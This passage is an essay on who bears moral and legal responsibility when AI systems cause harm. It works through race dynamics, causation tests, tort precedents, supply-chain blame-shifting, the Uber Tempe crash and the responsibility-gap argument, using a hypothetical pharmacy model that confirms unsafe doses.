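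Anthropic's chief executive makes the claim about worse actors in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", but in the same sentence he calls building it too fast "reckless". He uses the claim to defend developing AI at all, so it does not support a developer that skips a repair. Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what markets reward. He adds that Amodei's own company was winning the race. A company in the lead has more room to slow down than one struggling to keep up, as Anthropic's own policy recognises.

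The pharmacy developer knows that its own model sometimes confirms unsafe doses. It can't claim that patients would have been worse off with its rival's model unless it has evidence of how often that model does the same.

### Whether it matters that somebody else would have done it

A developer that claims a rival would have done it anyway must also show that this patient would have suffered the same loss, not just that the rival was about to launch. The rival would have had to launch in time, the pharmacy chain to build on the rival's model, and that model to confirm the same wrong dose. If the chance of the launch was 90%, the chance that the chain would then choose the rival was 80%, and the chance of the same error after that was 50%, the chance of all three was 36%. Waiting would then have cut the patient's expected loss from $100,000 to $36,000, even though the rival was very likely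 to launch.

The developer's failure to send its test results to the pharmacy chain is harder to excuse. No rival had those results, so nobody else could have sent them.

Sometimes, though, the harm really would have happened anyway, and philosophers disagree about what follows. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), Jonathan Glover separated two arguments that people often confuse, that a person's contribution is too small to matter and that someone else would make it instead. He answered the first with an example in which 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are each eating a bowl of 100 beans. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's bowl. In the second, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice one missing bean, but they all go hungry as before. Glover's solution was to count fractions of a harm, so that a bandit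 who takes a hundredth of each of 100 lunches has done as much harm as one who takes a whole lunch.

Counting each person's fraction of the harm doesn't answer the argument that someone else would do it anyway. If another bandit will take any bowl the first one leaves, nobody has more to eat because the first stays at home. Glover accepted that this argument can succeed if we judge acts by their results, but he thought people often overlook side effects, such as the example a refusal sets.

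In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither makes the man worse off than he would otherwise have been, but together they kill him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no one worse off by itself. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Two developers that both release a model with the same fatal fault could form such a group.

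A critic can ask why this should matter to a developer that can't influence the other one, since its own restraint would save nobody. The best answer is probably that having no principle like Parfit's would be worse, because each gunman could then point to the other and truthfully say that he made no difference, and we would have to accept that neither did wrong.

Shelly Kagan, in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011), still judged acts by their results but weighted each result by its probability. If a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25, one sale in every 25 triggers a new order. A shopper who doesn't know which sale it will be has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, which comes to one bird on average. Mark Budolfson has objected that real supply chains have a lot of slack, so one purchase is far less likely than that to change an order.

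Both points apply to developers. Suppose a fault will injure 1,000 people if every developer ships it, and there is a 2% chance that one developer's public refusal would persuade all the others to fix it. Refusing then prevents 20 injuries on average. A developer who replies that the real chance is nearly zero, as Budolfson might suspect, would need grounds for saying so. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX both responded favourably, according to Karpf. Such responses are easy to give, but they suggest that rivals' behaviour isn't completely fixed.

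### Employees who say that someone else would take the job

An engineer at the developer can likewise reason that if she refuses to prepare the faulty model for release, the company will find someone else to do it.

Bernard Williams described a case like this in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a chemist with small children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague tells him the job will otherwise go to someone with no scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more enthusiasm. On a utilitarian view, George should apparently accept, because both his family and the world would be better off. Williams objected that this ignores the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, which differs from our responsibility for what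 other people do if we fail to stop them.

Glover suspected that people who refuse in such cases may care too much about keeping their own hands clean. Williams later replied that a person can refuse without thinking about his own virtue, and that George might be thinking only about what the weapons do. Williams seems right about motives, but his reply doesn't settle what George should do if his refusal would make the weapons more dangerous.

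Real employees seldom know as much as George. An employer usually hires the candidate it rates highest, so it loses something if that candidate refuses, and the replacement gives up other work to take the job. A refusal matters more where few people have the necessary skills. But a careful employee may do some good by staying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking himself whether to work in AI at all. Part of his answer was that the risks depend heavily on how people build the technology, which matters a great deal when many others can build it.

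This is a reason to stay only for people who use their position. If the engineer stays because her replacement would be less careful, and then approves the faulty model without comment, she has done what the replacement would have done. She usually has options other than resigning or keeping quiet. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation, and OpenAI has a policy for employees raising similar concerns. These channels may not work, but an engineer who never tried them can't say that she had no alternative.

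### When each of several causes would have been enough

When several actors have each done enough to cause a harm on their own, the usual legal test of causation, the "but for" test, leads to the strange result that none of them caused it.

Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant consults models from four developers and approves a dose if any one of them confirms it. All four models have the same fault and confirm the patient's unsafe dose. If any one developer had not released its model, the other three models would still have confirmed the dose. On the but-for test, then, none of the four releases caused the harm, even though the patient would have been safe if all four developers had fixed the fault.

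American courts faced this problem in cases about fires. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by one of the railway's engines may have merged with other fires before burning the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, similarly treats each of several acts as a factual cause if each alone would have caused the harm at the same time.

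The NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which Braham and van Hees applied to votes, explains why. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed the idea, and Richard Wright named the test in 1985. For developer A, one sufficient set contains A's release, the wrong weight, the missing pharmacist and the assistant's rule that one confirmation is enough, but not the other three releases. Without A's release, this set is no longer sufficient, so A's release is a cause. The same reasoning applies to B, C and D.

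The test counts only what actually happened, so a rival that was ready to launch but hadn't done so doesn't stop the developer's release from being a cause.

The damages a defendant owes can still depend on what would have happened anyway. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed an exposed electric wire and died. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the company owed nothing for his lost future earnings. But the boy was already falling, so his fate without the wire was much less speculative than what a rival's unreleased model would have told this caregiver about this patient.

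### Measuring responsibility when causes overlap

The NESS test gives only a yes or no. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of degree in "Responsibility and Blame" (2004). They ask how many other things we would have to change before the outcome depended on the act in question. If the smallest such number is *k*, the act's degree of responsibility is

1/(*k* + 1).

An act that isn't a cause scores zero. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each winning voter could have changed the result alone, so *k* = 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6.

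In the example with four developers, A's release would be decisive only if B, C and D had all fixed their models. That takes three changes, so *k* = 3 and A scores 1/4, as do the others. A developer that says it made no difference is claiming a score of zero, which is wrong on this measure.

A score of 1/4 also doesn't mean that a developer owes a quarter of the damages. The four scores add up to 1 only by coincidence. If the assistant had needed two confirmations, each developer would have scored 1/3, for a total of 4/3. In the original pharmacy case, if fixing any one of the three failures would have prevented the harm, the developer, the pharmacy chain and the caregiver each score 1.

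The score also depends on what rivals actually did. If the three other developers had models ready but never released them, we hold their inaction fixed and ask what would have happened without A's release. We don't have to change anything they did, so A scores 1. A developer therefore can't lower its score by naming companies that would have taken its place.

The degree of responsibility is a flawed measure of blame, because if 100 developers had shipped the same fault, each would score 1/100, although none of them would have behaved any better. Chockler and Halpern have a separate measure for blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations that the actor thought possible. If A thought the other three models were equally likely to be all sound or all faulty, its degree of blame is ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = 0.625. This measure takes account of what A believed when it released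 the model, but not of whether A had a good reason to release it.

### A race between two developers

Developers can face a real collective action problem even when each is fully responsible for what it does. Suppose developers A and B must each choose to be careful or fast. If both are careful, each earns 5. If only one is fast, the fast one earns 8 and the careful one earns 1. If both are fast, each earns 3.

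A earns more by being fast, whatever B does. If B is careful, A earns 8 by being fast instead of 5 by being careful. If B is fast, A earns 3 instead of 1. B is in the same position, so both go fast and earn 3 each, when they could have earned 5 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. These payoffs cover only the developers, so the overall result is worse once patients' losses are counted.

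Liability can change this. Let *D* be the damages a fast developer expects to pay, which is the compensation it would owe multiplied by the chance it will have to pay. If the other developer is careful, going fast now earns 8 − *D*, which is less than the 5 from being careful when *D* is above 3. If the other developer is fast, going fast earns 3 − *D*, which is less than the 1 from being careful when *D* is above 2. So when *D* is above 3, each developer does better by being careful, whatever the other does. When *D* is between 2 and 3, each developer would rather do the opposite of what the other does, and one of them may still race.

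The chance of having to pay matters as much as the amount. If a fast developer would owe 10 but victims win compensation only 25% of the time, *D* is 2.5, which is too low. If they win 40% of the time, *D* is 4.

The table shows the payoffs to A and B in that order, with the outcome of each game in bold.

| Liability | Both careful | A careful, B fast | A fast, B careful | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
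| Neither pays | 5, 5 | 1, 8 | 8, 1 | **3, 3** |
| Each pays 4 if fast | **5, 5** | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Only A pays 4 if fast | 5, 5 | **1, 8** | 4, 1 | −1, 3 |

In the last row, victims can sue only A, perhaps because B is in another country or has no money. A then chooses care and B goes fast. A earns 1, down from the 3 it earned when nobody was liable, and patients who use B's model are still at risk. A's complaint about this rule is fair, and it is a good argument for making B liable. But if a court exempted A as well, both developers would go fast, and A's patients would be at risk too.

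Developers can also escape the dilemma without a court if each can see what the other is doing. If B knows that A will match whatever B does, B is choosing between payoffs of 5 and 3, so it chooses care. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors works roughly this way, but only if the companies can check on one another. This is why Amodei proposes that every leading developer give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has.

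### Industry custom, duress and necessity

A developer in court might argue that it only did what the rest of the industry was doing. American judges have treated this as a weak defense since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing barges of coal along the Atlantic coast when a storm sank the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed weather reports that would have made them seek shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Courts treat custom as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but they set the standard themselves.

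A court could therefore find the developer in the pharmacy case negligent even if its competitors also ship models with known dosing faults. Evidence of competitors' conduct might help the developer if it showed that nobody had yet found a practical way to fix such faults. It would help much less if the developer could have blocked dosing questions or warned its customers.

Duress is narrower still. In American criminal law, it generally requires a threat of unlawful force that a person of reasonable firmness couldn't resist, and a rival's plan to launch a product is not such a threat. Contract law recognises economic duress, but that doctrine lets a party escape an agreement it made under improper pressure and is no defence to a claim by an injured stranger.

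Necessity covers people who damage someone else's property to avoid a greater loss, but even then they may have to pay. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship battered the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay for the damage, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. Even if the pharmacy developer could show that an early release was necessary to save the company, the same reasoning would suggest that it should compensate the patient.

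### What competition excuses

A real collective action problem can excuse a developer for refusing a very large sacrifice that would protect nobody. If waiting a year would bankrupt a firm, and its customers would immediately switch to an equally dangerous product, we can't reasonably blame the firm for not waiting. The firm would have to show that both are true, and so far the large developers have shown neither.

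Competition also doesn't excuse a developer from precautions it can take on its own. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes a later promise by Amodei that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei admits that this is much shorter than the 60 days or more he discusses elsewhere, but a company may still be able to manage a short delay when competition rules out a longer one.

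A developer that blames the lack of common rules should help create them. In the game, each developer prefers 5 to 3, so a firm that complains about the race but resists a rule binding everyone is probably hoping to get the 8. The leading companies have at least begun to ask for rules. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and shared protocols for reporting incidents. 李's *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准* relays a report in The Information that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in talks about an industry standards body in September 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the companies should go ahead even without the US government.

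AI developers may not be able to coordinate fully on their own. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals for good reason, since companies could use a safety agreement to keep prices high or new firms out. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI argues that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. A common minimum standard of safety would leave companies free to compete on everything else.

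Asking for rules is also much easier than accepting them. Constantin points out that OpenAI's proposal for limits on AI capabilities doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In the game, a rule that nobody enforces leaves *D* at zero, and both developers still go fast.

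## Passing responsibility to suppliers, customers and users

AI developers, deployers and users sometimes blame rivals, but they more often blame someone else in the supply chain: the customers who wanted the product, the team that built another part, the firm that accepted the risk by contract, or the person who should have checked the result. Each of these excuses is sometimes valid, because companies depend on one another and nobody can check everything.

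### "Customers wanted it"

The pharmacy chain removed pharmacist review because customers disliked waiting. Customer demand is a company's best excuse when the customers bear the risk themselves, understand it and have a real alternative. Suppose the chain had told an adult plainly that no pharmacist would check her own prescription, and had also offered her the slower service with pharmacist review. She would have little to complain about after an ordinary mistake, and refusing to sell her the faster service would have overruled her choice about her own life.

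The chain's actual customers agreed to much less. Wanting a shorter queue didn't mean they wanted nobody to check the dose, and they couldn't accept the risk of a fault they had never heard of.

Companies may also overstate demand. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Google, which announced in January 2025 that it was building its AI features into its Workspace business plans. Customers paid $2 more a month and couldn't opt out, so their payments are hardly evidence that they wanted the features, though many may have liked them.

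Even real demand rarely leaves a company with no choice. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) quotes an AI engineer who feared that raising ethics with every customer would drive more of them away. But another engineer's executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns.

Customers' preferences still count for something, and negligence law has a formula for weighing them, which Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies to AI. Judge Learned Hand proposed it in 1947. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of the harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

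*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a pharmacist's review costs the chain $2 per prescription and the average customer would pay $1 to avoid the wait, so *B* is $3. For a dangerous medicine, review might prevent one $100,000 injury in every 10,000 prescriptions. *P* × *L* is then $10, and the chain should keep the review. For a mild medicine, review might prevent one such injury in every 100,000 prescriptions. *P* × *L* is then $1, and the chain could reasonably drop the review. On this approach, the customers' impatience adds $1 to the cost of being careful, but the chain must still weigh that cost against the risk to the patient.

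The patient may also be someone who never stood in the queue, and a customer can give up only her own protection. The chain could point out that we often impose risks on strangers without asking, for example by driving, but we allow this only if drivers take reasonable care. A passenger's hurry to catch a train doesn't change what the driver owes to pedestrians.

### "That is another team's part"

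Widder and Nafus wanted to know how engineers decide which harms are theirs to prevent. They interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, most of them for about an hour. The participants included employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, as well as university researchers and open-source contributors. The interviews show how some engineers reason, but not how common any attitude is, because Widder and Nafus recruited people partly through existing contacts and referrals.

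The participants readily accepted that AI can do harm, but they tended to think that preventing it was somebody else's job, usually elsewhere in the chain. An academic who had developed a general method for improving models saw no risks in it beyond the ways people can abuse any machine learning. An engineer who assembled translation demos from existing components did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework and placed final responsibility with the client who deployed the service. Further downstream, a technical lead at a firm that built virtual-reality services for defence clients was glad that program managers dealt with the users, and thought he shouldn't have to.

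Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts. Programmers have done this since the 1970s, and they deliberately hide the inner workings of each part so that other people can use it without understanding it. Large systems would be very hard to build otherwise, but modularity also splits up the knowledge someone would need to feel responsible. A student building cancer-detection software didn't know how the X-ray machines had produced his images, so he couldn't judge the limits of his data. At one company, engineers often filled in the ethics assessments, while a researcher who talked to customers thought it wasn't his role.

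Seeing the consequences could change what people felt responsible for. One client asked an engineer's team for what it called "object tracking". The engineer, who may have been the only person on the team to look at the training videos, saw garment workers who started at 6 a.m. and finished at 9 p.m. She realised the system would count their breaks as doing nothing. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away.

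Division of labour is a good excuse for an engineer who has reason to think a colleague has taken on the task and has the information to do it. The translation engineer only expected that whoever came next would know about bias. Widder and Nafus thought remarks like his were sincere and not attempts to escape blame, which makes the individual engineers easier to forgive. Their employers can't use the same excuse, because a company decides how to divide its work. If the pharmacy developer's testers assumed the release team would warn customers, and the release team assumed the sales staff would, the company still had the test results.

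Engineers also tend to treat control as all or nothing. Contributors to open-source projects sometimes say that they can't control what people do with their code. They can't control it completely, but they can make some uses harder. One participant's team removed parts of its tools that made it too easy to turn face detection (finding a face in a picture) into facial recognition (finding out whose face it is), although anyone determined enough could still have done it.

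The excuse becomes more plausible between companies, because one firm may not know that another exists. Hopkins and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses one company's model to turn doctors' speech into text and another company's model to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An electronic records platform connects the two. The speech company releases an update that works better overall but mistranscribes a few medical terms from doctors with certain accents. The wrong words enter patients' records and the sepsis model begins to miss cases. Several hospitals drop it, and the company that made it may never learn why.

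Hopkins and colleagues call this a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each firm can plausibly redirect blame to another. Their paper is a conceptual analysis, not a survey of firms, and the phrase is best read as describing what outsiders can prove. Without records of which version ran when, the hospital can't tell whether the speech company was careless about testing accents or tested well and was unlucky.

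How easily anyone can trace the fault depends on who owns each part of the system. A single company that owned every part could trace and repair the fault more easily, but it would have little incentive to admit the fault, and hospitals would find it expensive to switch to a competitor. If the parts came from many small independent suppliers, a hospital could switch to another sepsis model, but the new one might read the same faulty transcripts. The operator of an independent records platform would be well placed to notice a change, if it had a reason to look.

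### "The contract says so"

Companies can agree in advance who will pay for a failure. A disclaimer denies responsibility for certain losses, a cap limits how much a party pays, and an indemnity obliges one party to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other.

Suppose the pharmacy chain has agreed to indemnify the developer. The patient sues the developer and wins $100,000. The developer pays the patient and then recovers $100,000 from the chain. If the chain has gone bankrupt, its indemnity is worth little, and the developer bears the loss itself. Suppose instead that the contract has no indemnity but caps what the developer owes the chain at $20,000. If the patient sues the chain and wins, the chain pays $100,000 and can recover at most $20,000 from the developer. The patient receives the same amount under either contract.

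Such terms can be reasonable, but only if the chain knows what risk it is accepting and can negotiate. A chain that can insure itself cheaply might then sensibly accept more risk in return for a lower price. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a few companies supply most of the leading models and that changing supplier is expensive, so suppliers can impose non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers of AI agents to resist making promises about performance, because the main risk is that the agent will do something nobody predicted.

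In *Private Ordering and Generative AI*, Lilian Edwards and colleagues compared the terms of a range of generative AI companies in early 2023. They found that the companies tried to present themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines or social networks, even though their own models generate the content. The pilot study focused on copyright and data protection, and terms change often. Later in 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend certain business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. So suppliers will take on a risk when it helps them sell, but these copyright promises would not help a pharmacy facing an injury claim.

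None of these terms normally binds the patient, because a contract generally binds only the parties who made it. A caregiver who clicked "I agree" doesn't ordinarily give up the patient's claim, though the question is harder if the caregiver had legal authority to sign for the patient. Even people who do sign keep some rights. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had made a patient sign on admission. In the United Kingdom, a business can't use a contract term to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

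A contract also can't transfer blame. Even if the chain promised to pay for all the developer's mistakes, the developer would still be to blame for releasing a model it knew was faulty. If the developer hid the fault while negotiating the indemnity, that is a separate wrong, and the chain may have grounds to get out of the promise.

### "A human was supposed to check"

A company that sells an imperfect system often says that a person will review its output. This can be a serious precaution, but it can also give the company someone else to blame.

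In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named the problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish says this can happen by accident or by design.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which remained full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but the designers had given them misleading instruments, and managers had kept the reactor running despite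 weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Htin collects evidence that people are bad at supervising machines that usually work. In a 2016 experiment, participants in a simulated fire followed a robot instead of taking a clearly marked exit, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier. Before a Sriwijaya Air jet crashed in 2021, the pilots did not notice for several minutes that the automatic throttle had gone wrong. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine too much "automation bias" and the loss of attention during long periods of watching "vigilance decrement".

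Suppose people ask the pharmacy assistant about 1,000 unsafe doses and it wrongly approves 20 of them. A checker who examines every approval and catches 90% of the errors lets 2 through. If the checker has learned to trust the assistant and examines only one approval in ten, about 18 get through. The company still has two safeguards on paper, but the second now catches only about 2 of the 20 errors.

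Sometimes the checker couldn't succeed even with perfect attention. Htin gives the example of a tool that finds tumours from patterns that doctors cannot see. A hospital that asks a doctor to verify the tool's answers is asking for something the doctor cannot do. Caseworkers who use predictive software have a different problem, because people will blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they obey it. Htin would treat a deployer as negligent if it relied on a human check without designing the task around what people can do. For example, a court system might make judges write down their own reasoning before they see a computer's risk score.

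### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

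The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the classification changed, the car discarded the history of her movements, so it never predicted her path. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its operators had sometimes met people crossing there.

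The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and to brake hard only if that would prevent a crash, not just soften it. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, to avoid possible radar interference. That left Vasquez to stop the car. She had looked down about six seconds before impact, while her phone was streaming a television show, and looked up again about one second before.

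The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed recordings from the camera pointed at the remaining operator. The NTSB's chairman, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

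Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The county's prosecutors had worked with Uber, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. In her letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and gave no reasons. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

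NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the prosecutor told the judge Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, so a crash was only a matter of time. Her lawyers also said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone while her own phone played the show.

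Elish opens her paper with this crash, and Htin says that Vasquez absorbed the blame for the system's design. That seems right about the prosecutions but too generous about her conduct. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Vasquez could have watched the road, whereas nobody can check for invisible tumours, though the NTSB also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She can be to blame for looking away, and Uber for making it likely that an operator would and for removing safeguards that might have helped.

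The NTSB identifies a "probable cause" to prevent future accidents, and says it doesn't assign fault or blame. Federal law also keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Naming the operator's inattention as the probable cause therefore doesn't mean that she was more at fault than her employer.

### "The tool gave the answer"

Users can also shift blame back to the deployer. The pharmacy chain can say that the caregiver should have checked the assistant's answer, and the caregiver can say that the assistant was there to check the dose. If each relies on the other, the dose goes unchecked.

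The caregiver has a good excuse for trusting the dose. People consult a pharmacy because they can't judge doses themselves, and an assistant that carries a pharmacy's name gives them reason to trust it. Once the pharmacy chain had removed its pharmacists, the only person left to check the dose lacked the training to spot the error. The excuse is much weaker for the patient's weight, which only the caregiver could supply, and for the skipped warning. Even there, the warning's wording matters, because "Confirm the weight in kilograms" tells the user what to check, while "AI can make mistakes" is mostly useful to the company as something to cite later. Whether a user's mistake also gives the company a defence in court is a separate question of causation law.

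### Who should have told, and who should have asked

These excuses are persuasive partly because no single party knows both how the model fails and where and for what purpose it is used. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that we can coherently hold a party accountable only if it has knowledge and control at the same time. In a supply chain, one party often has the knowledge while another has the control.

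Control is hard to transfer, because the developer can't staff the chain's pharmacies and the chain can't retrain the model. But knowledge can be very easy to pass on, and an email with the test results would have left the chain with both the knowledge and the control it needed. So before we accept that a party couldn't have known, we should ask whether someone ought to have told it and whether it ought to have asked.

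| Party | What it knew | What it should have told or asked |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model sometimes confirms wrong doses | Tell customers about the fault, and ask whether any of them use the model for medicines |
| Pharmacy chain | No pharmacist reviews the answers | Tell the developer how it uses the model, and ask how often the model gets doses wrong |
| Caregiver | The patient's weight, or how to find it | Read the warning and ask a pharmacist if unsure |

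A party should speak up when it knows of a serious danger, has reason to think that others don't, and can easily tell them. It should ask when it has reason to suspect a danger and knows who might have the answer. The caregiver had no reason to think that test results existed, but the pharmacy chain did, since any professional buyer knows that developers test their models. As Rosen argued, we also expect more inquiry from experts whom others trust.

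How we should judge the chain depends on whether the developer told it about the fault, which the case leaves open. If the developer did, the chain can't plead ignorance, and removing the pharmacists begins to look reckless. If the chain asked and the developer lied, the chain has a good excuse for not knowing about this particular fault, though it should still have expected some errors. If the developer refused to answer, the refusal was a warning, and the chain could have kept its pharmacists or chosen another supplier. If the chain never asked and the developer never told it, both are at fault, and neither can use the other's silence as an excuse.

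Disclosure can also become a way to pass responsibility along. Companies often publish a model card, a short document that describes a model's uses and limits. Widder and Nafus found that some firms gave this work to contractors, and they suspect that companies like model cards partly because writing the facts down makes the matter seem settled. But a sentence about dosing on page 40 of a technical document does little to warn a pharmacy.

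In theory, each buyer could demand the information it needs in its contract. Reed and colleagues doubt that this will happen by itself, because suppliers want to keep their secrets and buyers may not know what to ask for. They describe a rule that has helped in finance, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms to make sure that companies doing outsourced work for them disclose anything that could seriously affect that work. These suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial customers. A health regulator could do something similar for pharmacies, although no disclosure rule can cover a danger that nobody has found. Reed and colleagues accept that some failures arise from the way several reasonable choices interact, and that in those cases ignorance may be a complete excuse for everyone.

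The law can also reward ignorance. Reed and colleagues point out that close monitoring produces evidence a regulator can use against the firm, while a firm that barely looks can plausibly say it didn't know. If a bank finds bias in its lending system because one regulator told it to look, it may have to answer to several others as well. In the pharmacy case, the developer tested its model for dosing errors, which puts it in a worse position than a rival that never ran the test and could claim it didn't know. Unless courts and regulators treat failing to test for an obvious danger as a fault in itself, careful developers will learn to run fewer tests.

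## Blaming the model's own behaviour

A developer that has run few tests can go further and say that nobody could have known what its model would do. Unlike blaming a supplier or customer, blaming the model doesn't identify anyone else who should have acted, or anyone who could pay compensation or deserve punishment. The most careful version of this excuse is a philosophical argument about the "responsibility gap".

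### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias set out the argument in "The responsibility gap" (2004). With an ordinary machine, we blame the maker for a faulty design and the operator for using the machine in a way the manual forbids. That works because somebody can say in advance how the machine will behave. A machine that learns from experience can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, and it may store what it has learned in a form that nobody can read. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns by trial and error how to serve a building and leaves a passenger stranded. His argument has three premises:

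1. People are to blame for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour.
2. Nobody can fully foresee or control the behaviour of a learning system.
3. The system itself cannot be to blame.

When a learning system causes harm, there may be nobody to blame. Matthias thought that society couldn't realistically give up such machines, and that its usual ideas of responsibility couldn't close this gap.

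Robert Sparrow concluded instead, in "Killer Robots" (2007), that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have tried to surrender. Its programmers can say they warned the army that it might choose the wrong target, and the commander can say that his orders didn't determine what it chose. Punishing the aircraft is pointless because it can't suffer.

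Sparrow accepted that programmers who disclose a system's limits can pass responsibility to users who accept those limits. The developer in the pharmacy case can't rely on this argument unless it told the pharmacy chain about its test results.

The second premise is also weaker for today's language models than for Matthias's lift. A developer usually finishes training a model before release, and every customer then uses the same model until the next update. Its answers are hard to predict because people can ask it almost anything and nobody fully understands the trained network. But the developer can test the exact model it will sell, as the pharmacy developer did.

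### Foreseeing a kind of error

We blame a drunk driver for deciding to drive, even if she can no longer steer by the time she hits someone. Philosophers call this *tracing*. Similarly, people at the developer and the pharmacy chain chose to release the model, to let it answer dosing questions and to remove the pharmacists, although none of them chose the assistant's answer to the caregiver. Tracing justifies blame only if the person was at fault for the earlier decision, given what they knew or should have found out. Rosen set the same condition for blaming someone who acts in ignorance.

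Those earlier decisions don't require anyone to predict a particular answer. Suppose a model wrongly confirms an unsafe dose once in every 10,000 dosing questions, and the errors are independent of one another. Over 100,000 questions, the company should expect ten errors. The chance of no errors at all is

(1 − 1/10,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. The company can't say which patients will receive a wrong answer, but it can be almost certain that some will.

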